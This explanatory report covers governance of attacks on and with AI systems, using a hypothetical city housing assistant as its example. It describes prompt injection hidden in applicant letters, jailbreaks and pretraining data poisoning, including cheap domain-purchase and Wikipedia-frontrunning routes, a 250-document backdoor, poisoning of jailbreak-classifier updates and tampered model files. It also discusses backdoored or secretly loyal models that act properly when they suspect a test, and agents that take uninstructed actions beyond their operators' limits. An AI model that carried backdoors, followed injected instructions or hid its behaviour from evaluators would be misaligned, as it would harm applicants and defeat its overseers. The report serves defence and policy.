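# Governing attacks on AI systems and attacks made with them: data poisoning, model manipulation, prompt injection and deepfakes

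## AI systems, the attacks on them and the rules that apply

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with deliberate attacks involving artificial intelligence. Some attackers target an AI system itself by corrupting the data it learns from, tampering with the program, or hiding instructions in the documents it processes. Others use AI to attack someone else, for instance by writing malicious software or faking a relative's voice on the telephone. Governance here means the rules that require or encourage people to prevent such attacks and to deal with those that succeed.

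Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance and measurement methods, sets out an official vocabulary for the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025).

### The parts of an AI system

A model is a trained program that turns an input into a prediction, text, an image or an action. Developers train it by running a learning procedure over a large collection of examples, the training data, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights then determine how the model behaves. The large language models behind chatbots are trained in stages. Pre-training on enormous quantities of text, much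 of it from the internet, gives the model its general abilities. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, to steer the model towards useful answers and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

An AI system is the model together with the data, instructions, software and tools around it. For example, a hypothetical city housing office handles 100,000 cases a year, about 400 each working day. It has bought an assistant that runs on a commercial language model. The assistant reads each applicant's letter, looks up the household's records and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves or changes. The company that develops and sells the assistant is the provider, and the city, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer.

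When a letter comes in, the assistant's software puts together one long text for the model. It starts with the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, which describe the task and the office's rules on priority. The letter follows, then any documents the software has retrieved from the city's databases, and then the caseworker's question. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions sharing a channel, because an outsider who can only supply data may still manage to supply instructions. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

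The model's output can be a draft letter or a request to use a tool, for example to search the housing register or send an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A system that acts in this way with little human involvement is called an agent.

The housing office's assistant has at least nine entry points:

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What an attacker could do there |
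|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone who can publish or alter web pages that the model's developer collects | Plant examples that later change the model's behaviour (data poisoning) |
| The city's old decisions, if the provider uses them for fine-tuning | Staff and contractors with access to the files | Teach the model to favour or reject a certain kind of applicant |
| Weights and model files | The provider's staff, its hosting company, an intruder at either | Alter, replace or copy the model |
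| Operator's instructions | The provider's engineers and the city's administrators | Rewrite the priority rules |
| Caseworkers' questions | Caseworkers, and anyone with a stolen login | Draw out records that the case does not require |
| Letters and attachments | Every applicant, and anyone who writes in an applicant's name | Hide instructions for the assistant, or doctor a scan so that the model misreads it |
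| Retrieved records | Landlords, employers and other agencies that feed the databases | Insert false facts or hidden instructions |
| Tools | Whoever has gained influence over the model's output | Send, change or delete records with the office's own permissions |
| Servers, accounts and ordinary software | Any hacker | Break in by conventional means |

The letters are hard to secure because anyone can write to a housing office and the office has to read what they send, so it cannot block them as it might block a network port. The pre-training data and the weights are difficult for a different reason, which is that the city never sees them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A flaw in one widely used model can therefore appear in many products at once, and the deployers of those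 products had no part in making the model and may have no means of finding the flaw.

### How NIST classifies attacks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to something that already exists, as a spam filter does with an email or a car's camera system does with a stop sign. Generative AI produces new content. The housing assistant is generative, though an office like this might well also use a predictive model to score fraud risk. The best-known attacks on predictive systems use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which such inputs made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed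 limit signs.

Attacks on AI systems can take place during training, deployment or both. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's weights or the program code. Once the model is in use, the attacker works through its inputs. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, involves both stages. In predictive systems, it is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input. This makes it harder to assign responsibility, because the tampering and the harm may occur months apart and in different organisations.

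The taxonomy bases its goals on the three long-standing aims of computer security: confidentiality (only the right people can see information), integrity (information and systems stay correct and do what they should) and availability (they work when people need them). US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises any of the three without lawful authority. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quotes this definition. At the housing office, a letter that sends the assistant into an endless task and stalls the queue attacks availability. A letter that moves its writer up the waiting list violates integrity, and one that gets another family's file copied into a reply breaches confidentiality.

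Vassilev and colleagues keep the terms "availability" and "integrity" but, as is usual in their field, write "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality". They use "privacy" to cover both leaks of personal data and theft of a model's weights or design. This matters if a drafter copies the word into a regulation, because data protection law generally doesn't cover the theft of a company's model weights.

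For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system, such as those meant to stop it producing harmful content. The system may work normally and its data may stay safe even as it carries out requests it should have refused.

The generative part of the taxonomy lists four forms of access an attacker may have: control of some of the training data, control of the model itself, the ability to send it queries, and control of a resource it will read, such as a web page or a document. The housing applicant has only the last of these, which is enough for an attack. A caseworker has query access. Every user of an open-weight model has control of the model, because anyone can download, run and change its weights.

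Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows next to nothing and uses the same interface as everybody else, and anything in between is gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they require no special access. Testers still assume a white-box attacker to find out how a system performs in the worst case. Keeping a model closed protects it less than one might expect, because some attacks developed against open-weight models also work on closed ones.

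Some of NIST's terms differ from those used in policy writing. The policy term "model manipulation", for example, covers both what NIST calls model poisoning (changing the weights or files) and what it calls evasion (feeding the model inputs designed to make it err). The terms may change again. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the 2025 edition used "AI", and other US agency documents from that autumn use the same term.

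The 2025 taxonomy leaves out conventional intrusions, such as a break-in to the server on which a model runs, because other security taxonomies already cover them. The last row of the housing office's table therefore falls outside it, and a rule that defined "AI attack" only by NIST's taxonomy would not cover a thief who logs in with a caseworker's password.

### Attacks, accidents and misbehaviour

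An AI system can be the target of an attack or the tool used to carry it out. When it is the tool, the victim is usually someone who never used the system, such as a bank customer or a schoolgirl whose face appears in a fake sexual image. One scheme can involve both kinds of attack, as when a fraudster gets past a chatbot provider's safeguards by tricking the chatbot into writing scam letters, then sends them to the public.

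Accidents are failures that no attacker causes. The assistant might cite a housing regulation that does not exist, or recommend refusal for single parents more often than for couples because past caseworkers did so. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws from their scope. Keeping them separate from attacks is also practical, because a deployer can estimate how often accidents happen by checking a sample of ordinary cases. If the assistant errs on one letter in a thousand, the office can expect about 100 bad drafts a year. That error rate is almost no guide to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker looks for a letter that makes the assistant fail and will keep sending it as long as it works.

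A model can also do harm that nobody told it to do. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so actions caused by an injected prompt or a planted backdoor count as instructed. The agencies describe the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

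Sorting real events this way takes evidence that may not exist on the first day. Suppose the housing assistant emails 300 household files to an unknown address. The caseworker who finds the email can say only that the files are gone. It was an attack if a letter contained hidden instructions, and an accident if an engineer mistyped the address in a template. If the logs show neither, the office may have a control incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, accordingly treats attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as one incident-management problem.

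Little is known about how common each kind is. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and the supply chain for seven. The other six categories, which include poisoning, adversarial inputs and bias, shared the remaining nine. The counts suggest that attacks made with AI are publicly recorded far more often than tampering with models, but they are weak evidence. Huwyler's misuse category includes prompt injection and jailbreaks as well as deepfakes and disinformation, so it mixes attacks on AI with attacks made with it. The database also includes only incidents that someone noticed and made public, and victims don't notice a well-made backdoor. Huwyler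 says under-reporting probably explains the low numbers for bias and drift (the slow loss of accuracy as the world changes), but the paper also names bias as one of the two most prevalent failures, which the published counts contradict.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a caseworker might get the housing assistant to explain how to forge a tenancy agreement. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, as when an applicant's letter contains a line, invisible to the caseworker, telling the assistant to recommend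 top priority.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect injection the attacker is someone else and the user, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, is in many cases the one harmed. A provider can respond to a jailbreak by suspending the user's account, but doing so after an indirect injection would punish the victim. The distinction is not always clear, because a user can also type an injection directly, and NIST's own text lists jailbreaking among the techniques used in indirect injections.

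### Who the attackers are

NIST's scheme classifies attackers by what they can access and what they know, not by who they are. This works for engineers, who have to fix a vulnerability no matter who might exploit it, but less well for legislators, because penalties deter some attackers and not others.

Criminals want money, and most of them use AI for fraud and extortion more than they attack it. States spy and sabotage. They can spend years stealing a model's weights or corrupting a supplier, and foreign courts can seldom reach them. Insiders, such as an engineer at the provider or a disgruntled caseworker, already have access that an outsider would need to gain, but they can be identified, are bound by contracts and risk losing their jobs. Political operators, such as campaign staff and firms that sell influence, deal mainly in fabricated media and disinformation, where a ban soon conflicts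 with the protection of political speech. Pranksters break chatbots for fun. They do little damage themselves, but anyone can use a trick they post online, including people who would not think of themselves as attackers, such as a housing applicant who has waited six years for a flat.

### The kinds of rule

A governance framework usually combines binding law, technical standards and official guidance. The state enforces binding law with penalties. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system. A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on through a standards body. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, and it may leave much of the detail to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assess their risks but, as Huwyler notes, lets them choose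 the method. Official guidance is advice from a public body, such as NIST's taxonomy, which states that it has no force of law. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the taxonomy, also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because they say this depends too much on the use. Whoever adopts the guidance must therefore decide.

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, but it can be far more specific than a statute. It can, for example, give a provider a set number of hours to report a break-in. Company policy, which includes a provider's terms of use and a deployer's internal rules, is the quickest to change, but the company that wrote it can weaken it just as quickly. The housing office needs both, because its own policy can settle which tools the assistant may use and who checks the drafts, but gives it no direct power over the training data or the weights. What the office can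 find out about those, or demand, depends largely on its contract with the provider.

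## Keeping poisoned data out of training

Data poisoning is the planting of corrupted examples in training data. An attacker can do this without breaking into any system, because developers collect much of their training text from web pages that strangers can write on, and may collect the corrupted examples without knowing it.

### How corrupted examples change a model

A language model learns by predicting text. The training program gives it a passage, the model estimates which token (a word or part of a word) comes next, and the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The program repeats this over billions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

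If a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase followed by gibberish, training on each one moves the model's weights a little towards producing gibberish after that phrase. Ordinary documents almost never contain the phrase, so they do little to move the weights back, which is probably why an attacker needs so few examples to plant a rare trigger. If an attacker instead wanted a model to say that Paris is in Spain, millions of accurate pages would counteract the poisoned ones.

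Poisoning can have four kinds of effect. General degradation makes a model worse at most tasks, and routine testing usually exposes it. Targeted errors are wrong answers on one subject, such as the dose of a drug or the income limit for a housing benefit, and testers find them only if they ask about that subject. Slanted opinions consistently favor some company, party or country. Propaganda sites written for chatbots to absorb are meant to produce this slant. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. For example, the housing office's assistant could draft sound decisions for years and still recommend top priority whenever a letter contained a certain phrase.

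Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank political slant as the least worrying kind of planted behaviour, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. They worry more about backdoors, and most about a future model that would serve an attacker's interests without a trigger.

### Poisoning the pre-training data

Hundreds of earlier papers assumed that an attacker could poison a dataset and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on ten popular datasets and found two weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

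Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and decide what later users will download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images. A second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets that copy Wikipedia on a predictable schedule. A vandal who adds false text to a page just before it is copied gets that text into the dataset, even if an editor removes it from the site an hour later. The researchers made no edits, but estimated from past ones that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of 35 other language editions they examined, 22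 were easier to poison.

In 2023 they knew of no real attack of this kind. Banerjee and Aarne describe one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

Poisoned data matters only if there is enough of it to affect the model. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer, since developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text and scattered 100, 250 or 500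 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began normally, then gave a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion used to train the smallest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model.

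This result is easy to overstate. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, and it is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also put the documents straight into the dataset, so they did not measure how hard it is to get 250 documents past a developer's filters.

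In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data so that an agent working on a user's computer would download and run the attacker's program when it saw a trigger. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. Counting any success in 32 tries favors the attacker, though a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times. The rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle-sized one and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

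However, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack used roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result came from a single training run with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, which had worked on only 10.5% of prompts on average with half a million documents. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can reliably plant a complicated action.

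A small amount of poisoned data can also do harm without a backdoor trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. A trade summary of the study, *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, concludes that hospitals need checks beyond the usual benchmarks, such as comparing a model's answers with a structured database of medical facts.

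In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in web page comments would reach a model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training datasets. They then simulated planted comments on their own copies of the pages. About 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could manage. An attacker who skipped pages without a comment section would need far fewer attempts. However, the estimate rests on one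 openly published filtering process, and the simulation did not include the spam protection that real sites run.

To measure the effect of such comments, Graf and colleagues also trained models on invented praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% poisoned data, preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 2.6 percentage points of the difference remained, and larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which was stronger in larger models and survived fine-tuning. One possible explanation, which neither group tested, is that fine-tuning on everyday conversation reshapes a model's general opinions but never presents the trigger, so nothing overwrites the behaviour attached to it.

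### Poisoning fine-tuning and feedback data

Fine-tuning datasets are usually private, so most outsiders can't access them, but contractors, data suppliers and sometimes users still contribute to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

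Human-feedback data records which of two answers a person preferred, and developers use it to train models to give answers people like. They often buy it from crowdsourcing platforms, where dishonest raters are hard to tell from careless ones. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which corrupting 1% to 5% of the preferences meaningfully shifted a model's outputs.

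Fine-tuning examples can also come from another model, and poison in them can be invisible even to someone looking for it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer thousands of general questions briefly. They deleted every answer in which a word list or an AI judge detected a reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like short, dull replies about temperature conversion and grammar. Other models fine-tuned on them, including models from a different company, still began to name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country.

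The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data. Their main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter was a capable model with a full description of the attack. After that filter had cleaned the data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when the researchers deleted a tenth of the examples at random. When another model reworded every answer, the rate fell only to 44%. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped one of four attacks, but a real defender would not have such samples. The attack's weakness is that it needs a lot of poison. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The danger therefore comes mostly from a supplier who controls a whole dataset, and much less from a stranger who adds a few files.

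Attackers can also poison some defences that learn from live data. Providers often run a safety classifier, a separate model that screens users' requests for jailbreaks. Under a method called Rapid Response, which Anthropic uses in its safeguards, the provider collects each new jailbreak that gets past the classifier, has another model write variations on it and retrains the classifier on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a copy of this process in *Rapid Poison* by submitting jailbreaks that also contained hidden instructions for the model writing the variations. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

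The researchers could make the classifier raise false alarms or miss attacks. In one test it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, and in another it blocked 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT. When they tried to make it miss attacks, up to 96% of jailbreaks that included a chosen theme got through. Requiring providers to update their filters within hours of a new attack would leave less time to check what goes into the update.

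### Why a cap on the percentage fails

A legislator who reads that 0.1% of poisoned data can corrupt a model might set a limit below that share. The table shows how many poisoned documents such limits would permit, based on the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The last column is for a hypothetical dataset of 10 trillion tokens.

| Limit on poisoned text | 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 10 trillion tokens |
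|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,100 documents | 155,000 | 6 million |
| 0.01% | 710 | 15,500 | 600,000 |
| 0.001% | 71 | 1,550 | 60,000 |

Only one of the nine cells is below 250. The rule gets looser as the dataset grows, so it is weakest for the largest models, which generally have the most users. A developer of the 13-billion-parameter model could meet the strictest limit and still have six times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish backdoor needed.

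Replacing the percentage with a fixed number, say 200 documents, would not solve the problem, because the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the percentage, and experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) indicate that a model's sensitivity also varies with its size and how far its training has progressed. The greater difficulty is that developers can't check either limit unless they can identify the poisoned documents, in which case they would delete them all. A workable rule has to cover things an inspector can see, such as where the data came from, who could change it and what checks the developer ran.

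### Source records and frozen versions

The main official advice on such checks is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

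The agencies start by asking developers to use authoritative sources where possible, to log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards, and to keep the log in a signed database that permits additions but no silent changes. If someone later discovers that a website was hostile, the developer can look up which datasets and models its data reached. Without the log, the developer may have to distrust them all to be safe. Keeping a log takes little work for a few thousand housing decisions but is a large engineering job for billions of web pages, and many datasets already in use have no such history to recover.

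A source record also doesn't show whether the content is honest. It would list a comment planted on a respected newspaper's site under the newspaper's name. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest treating comments separately from the article above them, or removing them before training. Removing them would also discard a good deal of genuine discussion, including answers to technical questions.

Freezing a dataset means fixing one version and making any later change visible. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. NSA and its partners recommend hashes for data in storage and in transit. They also want the original dataset to be digitally signed, and each revision to be signed by the person who made it. The US Air Force is building what an official calls a "golden record" of training data for its large projects, according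 to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*.

Hashes stop split-view poisoning because a substituted image no longer matches the original's hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish hashes. However, checking hashes also discards harmless images, because resizing a picture changes its hash too. When the researchers rechecked a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the original. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million.

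They proposed holding each copy of Wikipedia for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be applied before release. They estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. They had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, which has no editors and no trusted original to compare with. Freezing the data also doesn't remove poison that was there from the start, and the poisoned copy would still carry a valid signature.

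### Filtering and sampling

Developers already filter web text to remove spam, duplicates and gibberish, and the same tools catch crude poison. When Draganov and colleagues ran two of their filters on a standard backdoor dataset, both removed every poisoned example. Filters also discard good data. One of the two, an AI judge given no description of what to look for, flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

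A filter has to be almost perfect. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and the filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose, such as a routine technical note, worked better than a fake conversation with a chatbot, which is easier to spot. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting the data with another model removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Attackers can also practise on any filter whose code is public. Kim and colleagues argue that fixed filters encourage this, since a patient attacker will adjust the text until it passes.

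Sampling means having people read a random selection of the data. How well it works depends almost entirely on the size of the dataset. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. Inspectors who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of drawing any of 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3 million, and they would still need to recognise a poisoned document when they saw it.

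A sample is much more likely to include corrupt examples when it is drawn from feedback data. If 5% of the preferences are corrupt, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. Kim and colleagues recommend making such audits random, because raters who learn which items will be checked will cheat on the others. They also recommend focusing more of the auditing on raters who behave oddly and on examples that have a large influence on the model. They acknowledge that this influence is difficult to measure. Raters who collude can also make corrupt answers look like the consensus.

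### Contributors and suppliers

Limits on who may contribute work before poisoned data gets in. A website can require an account to comment, restrict how many comments one account can post and remove repetitive ones. A developer can cap how much any one rater or user affects the training data, and can hold new submissions for review. However, the attack in *Rapid Poison* succeeded with eighteen submissions, which an attacker could spread over eighteen accounts. The limits also do little to stop insiders.

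Accepting only established sources also reduces coverage, because it leaves developers with little text in languages that have few such sources. Those languages need protection more than most because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the text available online. A rule that simply required "trusted sources" could leave speakers of these languages with worse models.

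Supplier checks are the most important safeguard for a deployer such as the housing office, which never sees the pre-training data. NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can sign it truthfully after missing a backdoor in a careful check, or without checking at all. The EU AI Act goes further by making it a legal duty to counter data poisoning in high-risk systems, but that duty doesn't guarantee that the data is clean either.

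The city would get more from a contract that requires the provider to disclose specific facts: which kinds of source it used, whether it can produce hashes of the datasets, who could add to the fine-tuning data, which filters it ran and what share of the data it inspected by hand. The contract should also require the provider to tell the city if it later finds poisoning, and to replace the model at its own expense. A large provider may refuse some of these terms to a single city, since its data sources are a trade secret and sometimes a legal liability. Several cities buying together would have a better chance of getting them.

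The office can apply most of these safeguards itself to the one dataset it owns, the old decisions it gives the provider for fine-tuning. It can record which caseworker wrote each decision, restrict who may edit the collection, and have a second person read a random sample. It can also sign the final version before sending it, so that the city can prove it if the provider later trains on a file that doesn't match.

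## Protecting the trained model from tampering, deception and theft

Clean training data doesn't protect a model from attacks after training. An outsider can still deceive it with a doctored input, an insider can change its weights, and a competitor can copy its behavior.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier divides all possible pictures into categories, and many ordinary pictures lie close to a dividing line that people can't see. To make an adversarial example, the attacker looks for the small change that does the most damage:

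$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ is the correct answer, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the change. A common laboratory test sets the bound at 8/255, so the attacker may move each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to move every pixel. One who doesn't can test changes by querying the model, or build the picture against a similar model and hope that it also fools the target.

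Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested the attack on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They added black and white stickers that looked like ordinary graffiti, and their classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The result may not carry over to commercial cars, because they had trained the classifier themselves and a commercial car can also use other evidence, such as maps.

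The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights until it gets the altered pictures right. With seven attack steps per picture, a common choice, training takes roughly eight times as much computation. Adversarial training also makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the best results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. CIFAR-10 is one of the field's easiest tests, and ordinary models score close to 100% on it. The paper's model got about 94% of unaltered pictures right, and 74% under attack at the 8/255 bound.

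Certified robustness replaces testing with proof that no change within the bound can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the most widely used method for large image models, the developer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If at least a share $p$ of the copies agree (with $p$ above one half), nothing smaller than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

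can change the result, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 84% agreement, $R$ is about 0.5. More noise widens the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), who developed the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture. They certified correct answers for 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. A later method using image-generation models to remove the noise raised this to 71%.

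That radius is very small. It measures the total change across all 150,528 colour values in a standard ImageNet picture, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by only a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. A sticker changes the picture by far more than the radius allows. Text has no obvious equivalent of $\varepsilon$, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

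A legal requirement that a model be "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the size and kind of change the model must withstand. Checking a scanned payslip against the employer's record would be cheaper and safer for the housing office than buying a model hardened against doctored scans.

### Tampering by people with access

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to catch it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. It ranges from political slant through backdoors to what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes on the attacker's behalf in many situations without a trigger.

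A housing assistant secretly loyal to a property company might work out for itself which decisions would profit that company, and behave properly whenever it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to do this but may soon acquire them.

Narrower versions already exist. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can train open-weight models to hold secret loyalties that external tests don't detect. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour alone doesn't prove that anyone intended it, which would make prosecution difficult.

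Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers attract less attention and work directly with the training systems. The AI agents that now write code inside AI laboratories could also tamper with their successors. Insiders can tamper with some systems without access to the weights. In May 2025 the AI company xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which had begun raising a political topic in unrelated conversations.

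Banerjee and Aarne think crude changes to weights are fairly easy to spot. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model noticeably worse than its saved earlier versions. They worry more about someone training a poisoned model separately and swapping it for the real one. A precise edit can also get past routine tests. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original developer's. On a standard benchmark, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

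A model file can also carry malicious code. Pickle, an older format for saving models, lets a file contain commands that run when someone loads the model. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's collection, reported in *4M Models Scanned* (2025) that it had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 models. Many of these may be harmless, since "suspicious" is a broad label. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and descriptions of them. Buyers can largely remove the threat by requiring such a format in their contracts, although the numbers themselves may still contain a backdoor.

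### Looking for backdoors

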